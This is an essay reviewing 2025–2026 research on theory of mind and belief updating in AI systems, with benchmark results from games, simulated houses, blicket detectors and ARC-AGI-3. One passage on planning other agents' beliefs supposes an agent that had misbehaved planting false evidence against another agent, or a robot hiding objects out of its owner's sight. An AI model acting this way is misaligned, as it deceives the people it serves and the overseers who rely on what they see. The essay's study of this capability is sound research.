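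A model can fail to use evidence from an agent's actions even when it is given a list of possible goals. In an example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the only observed action was stacking block O on block R. The model wrote that this action could help achieve any goal that included O on R, then gave every goal on the list the same likelihood. Inverse planning would favour the goals that required this action, unless every goal on the list required it.

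### Adding minds to a world model

Fei and Zhao (2026) argue in *Mental World Modeling* that a world model should track people's mental states along with the physical scene. Their opening example, in which a woman's mug ends up in a cabinet while she is looking away, has the same structure as the knives example. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) had already reviewed work on "mental world models" in January, before their paper came out in July.

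Fei and Zhao's software, MENTIS, guides an existing language model through a series of steps without training it further. The model describes the scene and everyone's mental states, then works out what the person in question could know. For each of six possible next actions, it predicts how the scene and the mental states would change. It then scores each action on whether it fits the person's beliefs and goals, is physically possible, and is socially appropriate.

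They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 448 invented scenes in text, pictures or video. These are the average F1 scores out of 100:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Sees only the six options | 31.3 |
| Answers directly | 63.3 |
| Reasons before answering | 74.6 |
| Takes a majority vote of six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
| Uses MENTIS | 87.9 |
| Uses MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
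| Uses MENTIS without the physical scene | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

MENTIS helped most with scenes about relations between people. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these scenes rose from 66.5 when it answered directly to 92.9 with MENTIS, while its score on scenes about objects and resources rose from 74.0 to 88.0.

Scores fell 12 points when mental states were deleted from the written description, but the later steps rely on that description, so the deletion may have withheld information that a model would otherwise have used. The fall therefore doesn't show that the models ignore mental states unless MENTIS makes them write these down. Without mental states in the description, the models scored about the same as when they simply reasoned before answering.

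Some of MENTIS's advantage may also come from extra computation. Fei and Zhao reject this explanation because the majority vote scored 10 points lower. But the vote used six answers, which may not be a fair match for MENTIS because it makes 12 predictions about consequences alone. Better evidence for the method is that the older GPT-4.1 scored 84.9 with MENTIS, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.6 with the majority vote.

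The benchmark measures whether a model expects a character to do what people expect. People agreed almost perfectly with the answer key, but nobody actually experienced the scenes, and real people may behave less predictably.

Fei and Zhao also replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate steps with correct ones to find where it went wrong. Correcting its predictions of what would follow each action produced the largest gain from a single step, 3.5 points. MENTIS uses the same starting description to predict the physical and mental consequences separately. *SocialDreamer* (November 2026) predicts the physical result first and then the mental states that would follow from it. For instance, if the robot hands its owner a glass, how she feels next may depend on whether the glass breaks.

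### Does prediction require one theory?

One could accept Muchovej and colleagues' results and still argue that a system may predict people well without a unified theory. It might have one set of rules for food, another for films and thousands more for other situations, like the patchwork that Freeborn expects in most neural networks.

The food-truck experiments test this reply. Baker and colleagues compared inverse planning with a formula that used only the student's movements, such as whether he had walked towards a truck, and ignored what he might be thinking. The formula predicted people's ratings of his beliefs about as well as inverse planning did (a correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.78), but it was much worse at predicting their ratings of his desires (0.62 compared with 0.91).

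In a second experiment, participants had to work out where three hidden food carts were by watching someone who could see them. The researchers refitted the formula with 48 adjustable weights, up from 10, but its correlation with participants' average judgments was still only 0.61, compared with 0.91 for inverse planning. Simple cues were therefore enough for one kind of question but not for the others. These correlations measure how well each method matched the group's average, not whether each person reasons consistently or which method would better predict where real students eat lunch.

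Evidence from language models gives the reply more support. Sahin and colleagues found a general mechanism behind some false-belief answers, and it appears even in tasks that don't use natural language. Yet a mechanism that works across such different tasks is more abstract than a separate rule for each kind of story.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) had models plan actions that would give other agents particular beliefs. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than human participants. For some models, mistakes on related questions about beliefs predicted failures on the tasks, but for GPT-5 they did not. If GPT-5 used the same theory of mind to answer the questions and plan its actions, we might expect its errors to coincide, although poor planning could also have caused some of its failures.

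GPT-4o's results are evidence against the reply, at least for that model. Its predictions matched the human-like rules less well for films than for fruit, so whatever it had learned about one didn't fully carry over to the other. A better test would give a current model many pairs of situations that really are equivalent. If it predicted actions accurately in all of them but still drew inconsistent conclusions about desires, the reply would be correct for that model. The inconsistency could still matter to someone who relied on the model. A robot might correctly predict that its owner will walk past the apples to look for oranges, then conclude from her walk that she likes apples and bring her one.

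## Do AI systems act on what they infer about others?

If a robot predicts that its owner will look for her knives in the drawer, it must still use that prediction to help her, perhaps by telling her they are on the shelf before she starts searching. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, which covers predictions like this one, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to respond well to another agent's behaviour. They argue that most benchmarks test only prediction. This is often enough with people, because someone who can predict a partner's move will normally take it into account, but they think nobody can assume this of a language model.

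### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind over T rounds as a loss,

L = D( φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T) ),

where a₁ to a_T are the other agent's actions and â₁ to â_T are the predicted ones. The function φ picks out what the tester cares about, which may be the actions themselves or the beliefs and goals behind them. D is a distance, such as the percentage of wrong predictions. Their measure of functional theory of mind is a regret,

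Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T,

where rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and r*ₜ is what the best possible policy would earn against the same partner. No prediction appears in this formula. An agent can therefore do perfectly on it without representing anyone's beliefs, and the researchers accept this.

They compared the two measures in 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a player who always made the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best policy is to play paper every time, which earns 100 points. Random play earns about 0, a regret of 1 point per round.

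| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round, if it had played the best reply to its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Acting on its predictions would have earned LLAMA-2 about 95 points, but it earned about 3. It chose the three moves roughly equally often, which is the safest strategy against an unknown expert but works very poorly against an opponent who never changes strategy. The table-based learner, which only records what happened after each combination of moves, did far better.

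The 96.8% may overstate what LLAMA-2 infers about its opponent, though, because after 50 rounds of "rock", a language model can predict the next one just by continuing the list. When the researchers asked Mixtral to predict the next move instead of reading the prediction from its next-word probabilities, its accuracy fell to 59.6%. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in prompting rather than from a failure to act on what the model knows.

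DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem, playing better than it could have by acting on its predictions. Similarly, the models in Allen's physics puzzles sometimes succeeded with actions whose results they mispredicted. But against a tit-for-tat opponent, whose moves depended on the model's previous ones, DeepSeek-R1's regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the table-based learner. Its success against the fixed player may have come from repeating whatever had just won.

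### Opponents that adapt

All these models are now old, but Sohail and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones between August and October 2025, against opponents that adapt. In their inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that anticipated its choices, and earned about as much as people did. It did better than people at rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths.

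The researchers also had some models predict the employer's choice before making their own. Average payoffs rose from 18.5 to 27.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Gemini's predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Perhaps the extra step helped Gemini by leading it to vary its choices, since the groups that switched more often also tended to earn more.

A higher payoff is therefore weak evidence that a model understands its opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) avoided relying on payoffs by using opponents whose beliefs they could read. In their version of hide-and-seek, each player picks one of two places, and the seeker wins if both pick the same one. Otherwise the hider wins. The opponents are programs with known rules for updating their beliefs, so a tester can compare a model's forecast with the true probability of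 each move.

GPT-5.4 played 50-round matches, as either the hider or the seeker, against a program that models how another player learns. In one condition, GPT-5.4 had to estimate the program's strategy, predict its next move and state the best reply before acting. This raised GPT-5.4's payoff by 9 points per match as the hider and by 1.7 as the seeker, though the gain as the seeker could be chance.

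A model also needs to play against an opponent long enough to learn about it. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports that reasoning about the opponent "does not yet pay off" for leading models in games lasting a single deal, but a model can learn little about its opponent from one deal.

### Hints and shared words

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns the board game *Decrypto* into a test in which a player has to think about a partner and an opponent at once. Alice and Bob share four secret words, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a hint for the word each digit stands for. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both try to guess the code, which Alice then reveals. Eve doesn't know the secret words,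 but she sees more hints for each one as the game goes on. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they last eight turns.

Human pairs won four of ten games against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. When the researchers replayed the games with a model in Bob's place, responding to the human hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17% of the time and GPT-4o won 3%. A simple program that ranks words by similarity never won with human hints, but two copies of it played better together than any pair of language models tested. Partners who associate words in the same way can therefore do well without modelling each other.

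Lupu and colleagues also asked Alice, after she had given her hints, to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed right about 52% of the time, but Claude 3.7, o1 and most of the other models predicted on nearly every turn that she would guess right. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve has seen no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Telling Alice that Eve did not know the secret words made no difference. If Alice expected Eve to guess right, she should have chosen different hints.

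Only the older Llama 3.1-70B avoided this mistake. The researchers conclude that newer reasoning models can be worse at theory of mind, but the result depends on the measure. Llama was less accurate than the others at predicting Eve's exact guess, because a model that always predicts success will be right about half the time. The newer models also date from early 2025 or before.

Another of their tests reveals the secret words to Eve and asks what a second eavesdropper would have guessed. Most models recognized that the second eavesdropper would not know the real words, but none matched its own earlier guesses more than 10% of the time. This standard is harsh because the researchers asked each question independently, so the model could not see its earlier guess, and several wrong guesses may be equally reasonable.

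Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) removed the eavesdropper and the hints in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list without communicating. One is a tailor, the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

If the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both equally. If the tailor knows the surgeon's profession but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's, they should both pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing and the tailor should realize this. If neither knows the other's profession, the intended answer is "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession.

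Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the intended word nearly 100% of the time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models did so only 20% to 30% of the time, compared with about 6% for two players picking at random. When neither player knew anything about the other, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew.

Gemini's lead may be partly an artefact, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may reflect its own word associations. The others were mostly small open models, so the results provide little evidence about other companies' best systems. The researchers haven't yet tested people, so it is hard to know whether two sensible strangers would settle on "bicycle".

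### Sharing a house

Acting on a belief is harder when it takes many steps. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks set in simulated houses, mostly for teams of three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet a bowl belongs in but be unable to reach it, while a partner who can reach every cabinet doesn't know which one to use.

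An AI coding agent writes each task, starting from a formal goal. The goal may include nested knowledge, such as A knowing that B knows that the fridge is open. A program checks that the nesting is as deep as requested, up to three levels, and two language models grade the task's quality. The researchers then discard the task if the team fails a trial run in which every agent has all the private information, since the difficulty must lie in moving around or handling objects. Without this check, 51% of the tasks were physically unsolvable. In a manual review of 50 tasks, 49 had the right nesting depth.

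The benchmark scores whether the team gets the objects into the right state, and separately asks each agent what another agent knows. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded, averaged over three runs, from the May 2026 paper:

| Model | Standard set, acting | Standard set, answering | Hard set, acting | Hard set, answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
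| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasize that no model completed any hard task in all three runs, which is less bad than it sounds. If a model succeeds in 8.3% of attempts and its attempts are independent, it will succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 1,700. The scores seem to come from 40 tasks in each set, not all 150, because every overall percentage for success in all three runs is a multiple of 2.5.

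On the hard set, the models scored far higher on answering questions than on completing tasks. But the researchers produced this set by giving the coding agent mostly examples that leading models had failed to complete, which lowers the scores for acting but not for answering. Every model answered more questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard one. On the standard set, both Gemini models scored higher on acting than on answering. These results show that a model can be better at either answering or acting, but not that models generally know more than they use.

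The depth check is also less strict than it appears, because the score for acting depends only on the physical part of the goal. A team that put the bowl in the right cabinet would pass even if none of its members knew what the others knew.

### Planning what someone will believe

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, GPT-5 mostly completed planning tasks that required models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects. For instance, a model could make Sally wrongly believe that her marble is in the basket by letting her watch it go in, sending her out of the room and then moving the marble.

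The researchers combined four subjects of belief, such as where a person is or what setting a device has, with six patterns of true and false beliefs. Some of these are beliefs about another character's belief. A task can require up to three such goals at once, and each appears in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding, for 600 tasks in total. Each task also has a question version, in which the model reads a story where the goal comes about and says who believes what. These are the success rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

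| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the four models on the questions, although it was by far the best at acting. It completed 74 tasks whose questions it had got wrong. The researchers suggest that training models to work as agents may have prepared them better for acting than for answering questions.

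People scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and their success varied less across settings than any of these four models' did. The human sample excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks, so it doesn't represent the general public.

Like theory of mind in general, the ability to plan what someone will believe can be used to help or to deceive, because an agent can often change what people believe by controlling what they see. An assistant could show a user the latest flight data so that she realizes her friend's plane will be late. An agent that had misbehaved could plant evidence against another agent where people would find it. A household robot could move the knives while its owner was watching, so that she knew where they were, or wait until she had left.

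All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. The researchers consider this a good sign for safety, but it offers limited reassurance. False beliefs are harder to produce because the agent must also keep something out of sight, so the difference needn't reflect any reluctance to deceive. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models, which suggests it may shrink as models improve. The experiment was also limited because the characters always went where the model sent them. It gave the models no motive to deceive anyone, so it can't show whether they would.

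### Finding the cause of a failure

When a team in EnactToM puts the bowl in the wrong cabinet, the agent that knew the right one may not have realized that its partner didn't know. Or it may have forgotten, run out of messages or planned badly. One way to find out which explanation is right is to supply what the agent might be missing and see whether it then succeeds.

Riemer and colleagues told LLAMA-3 70B its opponent's next move in rock-paper-scissors, but it still scored 0.24 points per round less than perfect play would have. This shortfall can't have come from failing to predict the opponent, because the model had been given the move. It fell to 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximizing the reward, and to 0.10 when the researchers also removed the table of payoffs. Since removing information helped, the model probably had trouble handling a long prompt.

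GPT-5.4 failed at a different point. In six recorded games of hide-and-seek, it favoured the best reply in 36 of 54 decisions. When Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent believed about GPT-5.4's next move, it did so in 52 of 54. It could use the belief but had trouble working it out. In a separate test, its estimates of that belief were typically off by about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas always answering 0.5 would have been off by 0.11. It had only nine rounds at most to learn from, but a model trained for the task did better with the same evidence.

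*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a description of what a speaker in a real counselling or persuasion dialogue believes, wants, intends, feels, knows and trusts. Without seeing the dialogue so far, the model must pick which of four continuations fits. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 80% to 87% of the time. GPT-5 chose correctly only 15% to 17% of the time, although it was right about 95% of the time when inferring such mental states from a dialogue.

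The forecasting task tests literal theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definitions, because the model predicts what somebody else will say and never has to act, although Yadav and colleagues call it functional. GPT-5 scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have favored particular wrong answers, which GPT-4o had written to resemble the right one. With unrelated wrong answers, GPT-5 scored up to 95%. A professional counsellor answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly, so an expert could find the answers to at least those questions, but a second expert got only 80%, the same as Gemini.

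A tester can also rule out causes by designing a simpler task. In the game with the tailor and the surgeon, everything a player needs is in one short prompt, so a poor memory for earlier events can't explain a wrong choice. Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the errors in the models' written reasoning. When only one player knew the other's profession, the most common errors were about what the other player knew. In many other failures, the reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but their choices still didn't match. The researchers haven't formally checked Gemini's classifications against human ones, and a model's written reasoning may not have produced its choice.

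The causes are hardest to separate in EnactToM. Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 to "epistemic coordination", meaning problems getting the right knowledge to the right agent. In one case, the only agent that knew which table to use first messaged a partner it couldn't reach, then told a reachable partner something irrelevant. It may have misjudged what its partner needed to know, or it may just as well have lost track of who could receive its messages.

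The trial run with all private information revealed doesn't show why the team failed, because it removes the need to communicate as well as the need to work out what others know. A more informative control would tell each agent who knows what but keep the facts private. If the team then put the bowl in the right cabinet, it probably failed earlier because the agents misjudged what the others knew. If it still failed, poor planning or poor use of messages would be a more likely cause.

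## How reliably do AI systems improve their understanding?

A robot that wrongly expects its owner to look in the drawer is still useful if it learns from the mistake. To do that, it has to change its beliefs by the right amount in response to evidence, and look for the evidence it most needs. Its owner also needs it to do both every time. Researchers measure these three things separately because a system can be good at one and bad at the others.

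### Updating, searching and repeating

Suppose the new induction hob won't heat a pan. The robot assigns equal probability to two explanations, that the pan is unsuitable and that the hob has an intermittent fault. It tries a second pan, which heats. If that would happen 80% of the time when the first pan was unsuitable and 20% of the time when the hob was faulty, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the first pan is unsuitable from 50% to 80%. A robot that raised it only to 60% would have updated in the right direction but by too little.

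Testers can make this comparison only if they know the right probabilities. Often they find out only what the fault turned out to be. They can then use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. If the pan was to blame, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and the timid robot's 60% scores 0.16. If the hob was faulty, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the timid robot does better. If the pan is to blame in 80% of many such cases, the scores average 0.16 and 0.20. Statisticians call such a score *proper* because a forecaster gets the best average by stating the true probability.

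*Expected information gain* measures how useful an experiment is likely to be. It is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty afterwards, in bits. Trying a second pan would change the odds from even (1 bit of uncertainty) to 80–20 (0.72 bits), so its expected gain is 0.28 bits. Trying the first pan again has an expected gain of zero if it would fail either way.

Testers can report reliability as the share of tasks a system solves in all of k attempts. If the robot has a 90% chance of diagnosing each fault correctly and its attempts are independent, it will be right five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). But a robot that always diagnosed nine kinds of fault and never the tenth would also average 90%, and it would solve 90% of the tasks in all five attempts. Testers have to repeat the same tasks to tell these robots apart.

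### Following the evidence

A tester who invents a world can know exactly what a system should believe about it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built a simulated laboratory called ProteinWorld, with made-up protein classes and experiments linked by random probabilities. The model starts with fixed probabilities for the classes, chooses experiments, and states new probabilities after each result.

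The researchers measured the error with KL divergence, which heavily penalizes ruling out something that is still possible. In the hob example, stating a 60% chance that the hob is fine, instead of 80%, would give an error of 0.13 bits. Stating that it is certainly fine would give an error of about 3.3 bits, even with their rule of treating zero as one in a million.

Language models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Recent reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over ten or more results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. However, a model can calculate an exact answer only if it has the probability of each result under each hypothesis, and these probabilities are rarely known for a real hob.

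Models are less reliable when they must judge the strength of evidence themselves. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gave them evidence in criminal cases. Their verdicts roughly followed Bayes' rule, but they became much less likely to convict when weak evidence came after strong evidence, even though the order shouldn't matter. Telling them to follow Bayes' rule didn't fix this. In repeated games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, at first changed its beliefs by about the right amount but later changed them too little.

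Models also differ in how much the same evidence changes their confidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), 16 pieces of scientific evidence raised confidence in the true outcome by the equivalent of going from 50% to about 73% for Qwen3 without reasoning. Claude Opus 5 changed least, by the equivalent of going from 50% to 58%. A small change can be reasonable, since a model that had already learned much of the evidence in training would have less reason to update.

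### A map that has to change

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested searching and updating together in *Theory of Space*. They put models in three connected rooms containing 12 objects. A model could turn, look around, walk to an object it could see, or stop, and had at most 20 steps. Its only task was to learn the layout, and it then answered questions about it. One version showed the model images, and the other gave short descriptions of where each visible object was.

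The researchers also gave models the observations collected by a simple exploring program, so that they only had to reason about them.

| Model and version | Accuracy after exploring for itself | Accuracy with the program's observations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 46.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5% | 86.5% |

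Three people who explored a few of the same kinds of scene averaged 96.4% with images and 86.7% with text.

GPT-5.2 also scored 83.9% with text observations from a more basic program than the one in the table. The basic program took about nine steps, fewer than the 11.4 GPT-5.2 averaged by itself. The program in the table was built to remove as much uncertainty as possible, but looking more is probably not the only reason it helped. When GPT-5.2 explored by itself, it tended to go through each new door as soon as it saw it, leaving the room it was in partly unexplored.

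After the first exploration, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects and had the models explore again. With images, GPT-5.2 kept its old answer about which way a turned object faced in 68.9% of cases, compared with 5.5% with text. It also took about six more steps after seeing the last changed object. Zhang and colleagues call the tendency to keep outdated beliefs *belief inertia*.

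The 68.9% probably exaggerates this inertia, because GPT-5.2 was poor at identifying which way objects faced. When first shown an object in an image, it got the direction right 33.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The measure counts any repeated answer as inertia, even if the original answer was wrong, so a model that answered "north" for every chair would score 100%.

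The results for position are better evidence of inertia, because GPT-5.2 judged positions fairly well at first. After an object moved, GPT-5.2's errors tended to be towards the old location. This bias scored 34.7 with images and 12.5 with text, on a scale where an unbiased model would score about 0 and the maximum is 100.

GPT-5.2 also changed beliefs that it should have kept. When it had to draw a map at every step while working from images, its estimate of a previously seen object's location remained at least as accurate as before in only 56% of checks. Drawing the maps may have caused some of these errors, since models did slightly worse on the questions when they had to write out a map first.

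### Dropping right ideas and keeping wrong ones

A model's written reasoning can show when its conclusions changed. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Both models scored below 1%.

Most often, a model learned what an action did but not how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. But it never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern.

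Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout.

A model could win a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It took the win as support for its theory, decided on the next level that it had to click every target, and never recovered.

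Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 committed to wrong hypotheses, sometimes after finding a right one. In one game, it discovered at step 23 that it should rotate a shape and then place it, but by step 60 it was pursuing false signs of progress. GPT-5.5 more often had the right idea but failed to settle on it. It noticed that one game mirrored its movements, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

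These descriptions may not fit the official runs exactly, because GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs in which it was prompted to explain itself. The official harness also didn't keep private reasoning, so a model may have lost some of its good ideas rather than rejected them.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) reports very different results with another harness, which let models write programs and search a complete log of the game. Opus 4.7 scored 46.8% on the public games, and the newer Opus 5 scored between 96.9% and 99.95% in three runs.

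Later models also seem to fail differently. ARC Prize now describes leading models as closer to all-or-nothing, because once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. When GPT-6 Astra could write programs, it compared its predictions with what happened. That check could have exposed Opus 4.7's theory of teleporting, which would have led to wrong predictions even on the level that Opus won.

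### Finding a cause by experiment

Psychologists have long used a *blicket detector* to study how children learn causes. The machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. In some versions any one blicket is enough, and in others all of them must be on the machine. The player has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

Suppose a player knows that exactly two of four objects are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, so there are 12 possible explanations. If the player puts one object on the machine, it would light up under three of the 12, for an expected information gain of 0.81 bits. With two objects, the machine would light up under six, for an expected gain of 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no result can give.

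*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with a program that always chose the most informative action. The models explored less efficiently and did worse when the machine needed all the blickets to turn on. The program found the answer every time under both rules, so the models' difficulty didn't come from a lack of available evidence.

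GPT-4o explored best, but still did worse on the "all" rule when the researchers gave it the program's observations, so it evidently had trouble interpreting evidence. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes explored less efficiently than random play but gave nearly perfect answers with those observations, so its main problem was finding evidence. Performance improved when the researchers had a model list many hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible.

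A year later, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested newer models and adults with four objects. Players didn't know how many were blickets, so there were 32 explanations. These are the shares that identified both the objects and the rule:

| Player | All blickets needed | Any blicket enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
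| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |

Samiei and colleagues defined the top human players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. They emphasize that even strong models generally fell short of this group on the "all" rule, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Its successful runs on the "all" rule took 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. The "any" rule is now too easy to be informative for at least some systems, since every agent in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) solved it every time.

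People often test an idea by looking for examples that fit it. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. The rule was that the numbers increased. Someone who guesses "even numbers" and tests 8-10-12 will hear "yes" and learn little. Testing 1-2-3 would also get a "yes", which would show that the guess is wrong.

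In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models similar puzzles and found the same habit. They then tried prompts psychologists had developed for people, such as one that encourages testing opposites. In the six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. The prompts were less reliable in the five models that didn't, where one raised the average from 19% to 25% and the other lowered it to 13%.

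The Qwen3 models solved more puzzles with reasoning turned on, even though a smaller share of their tests could have proved a guess wrong. A shortage of such tests was therefore not the models' only problem.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. Like researchers who want to improve an AI system, the models don't have a list of 32 explanations. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

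Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt. A model would score 2 if it took 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on the seven problems it agreed to work on, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123.

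The leading models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a given result has therefore improved much faster than the quality of their best results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since an experiment with a predictable result has little expected information gain. Models have now closed about half the gap between the error from using the previous score as the prediction and the smallest error that chance variation allows.

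The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. Training the same system twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. In the records Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

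TasteVal also provides a clear score after each experiment, which much real research doesn't. When the researchers withheld these scores on four problems, Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also put Opus 5.0 at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores.

### One run or several

Many tests of AI systems have the same weakness as Fable 5.1's experiments. For example, ARC Prize's single-run scores for GPT-6 Astra can't show which games it would fail again. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 public games, but that its performance varied between runs. *Memento 3* (2026) therefore argues that comparisons on these games should examine how stable results are over repeated runs.

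Some researchers report the best of several attempts, which hides unreliability. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, but only a 25% chance of succeeding both times. According to Wu and colleagues, a published score of 97.4% for Fable 5 on the public games counts the better of two attempts.

Their own three runs with Opus 5 are better evidence of reliability. Opus 5 completed 181, 179 and 183 of the 183 levels, so even if it never failed the same level twice, it completed at least 177 levels (97%) in all three runs. The prompts and modes differed slightly between runs, so these were not exact repeats.

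Samiei and colleagues ran each model four times on each of six sets of blickets. On the "all" rule, GPT-5 failed two of its 24 runs, for an average success rate of 92%. But those failures could have come from one set or two, so GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on only four or five of the six sets.

### After the session ends

The models in Wu and colleagues' study had fixed weights, so they had to save anything they learned about a game in files. After finishing a level, they never reused 74% of their earlier programs. They rewrote many of the others, generally keeping the rules of the game and dropping details such as the size of the board. Discarding programs did little harm because the log still contained every move.

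The models never deleted anything from their notes. In one game, Opus 5 correctly worked out how many cells its character occupied, added a mistaken correction, and later restored the first answer. All three entries stayed in the file, and the only way to tell which were right was to check the log.

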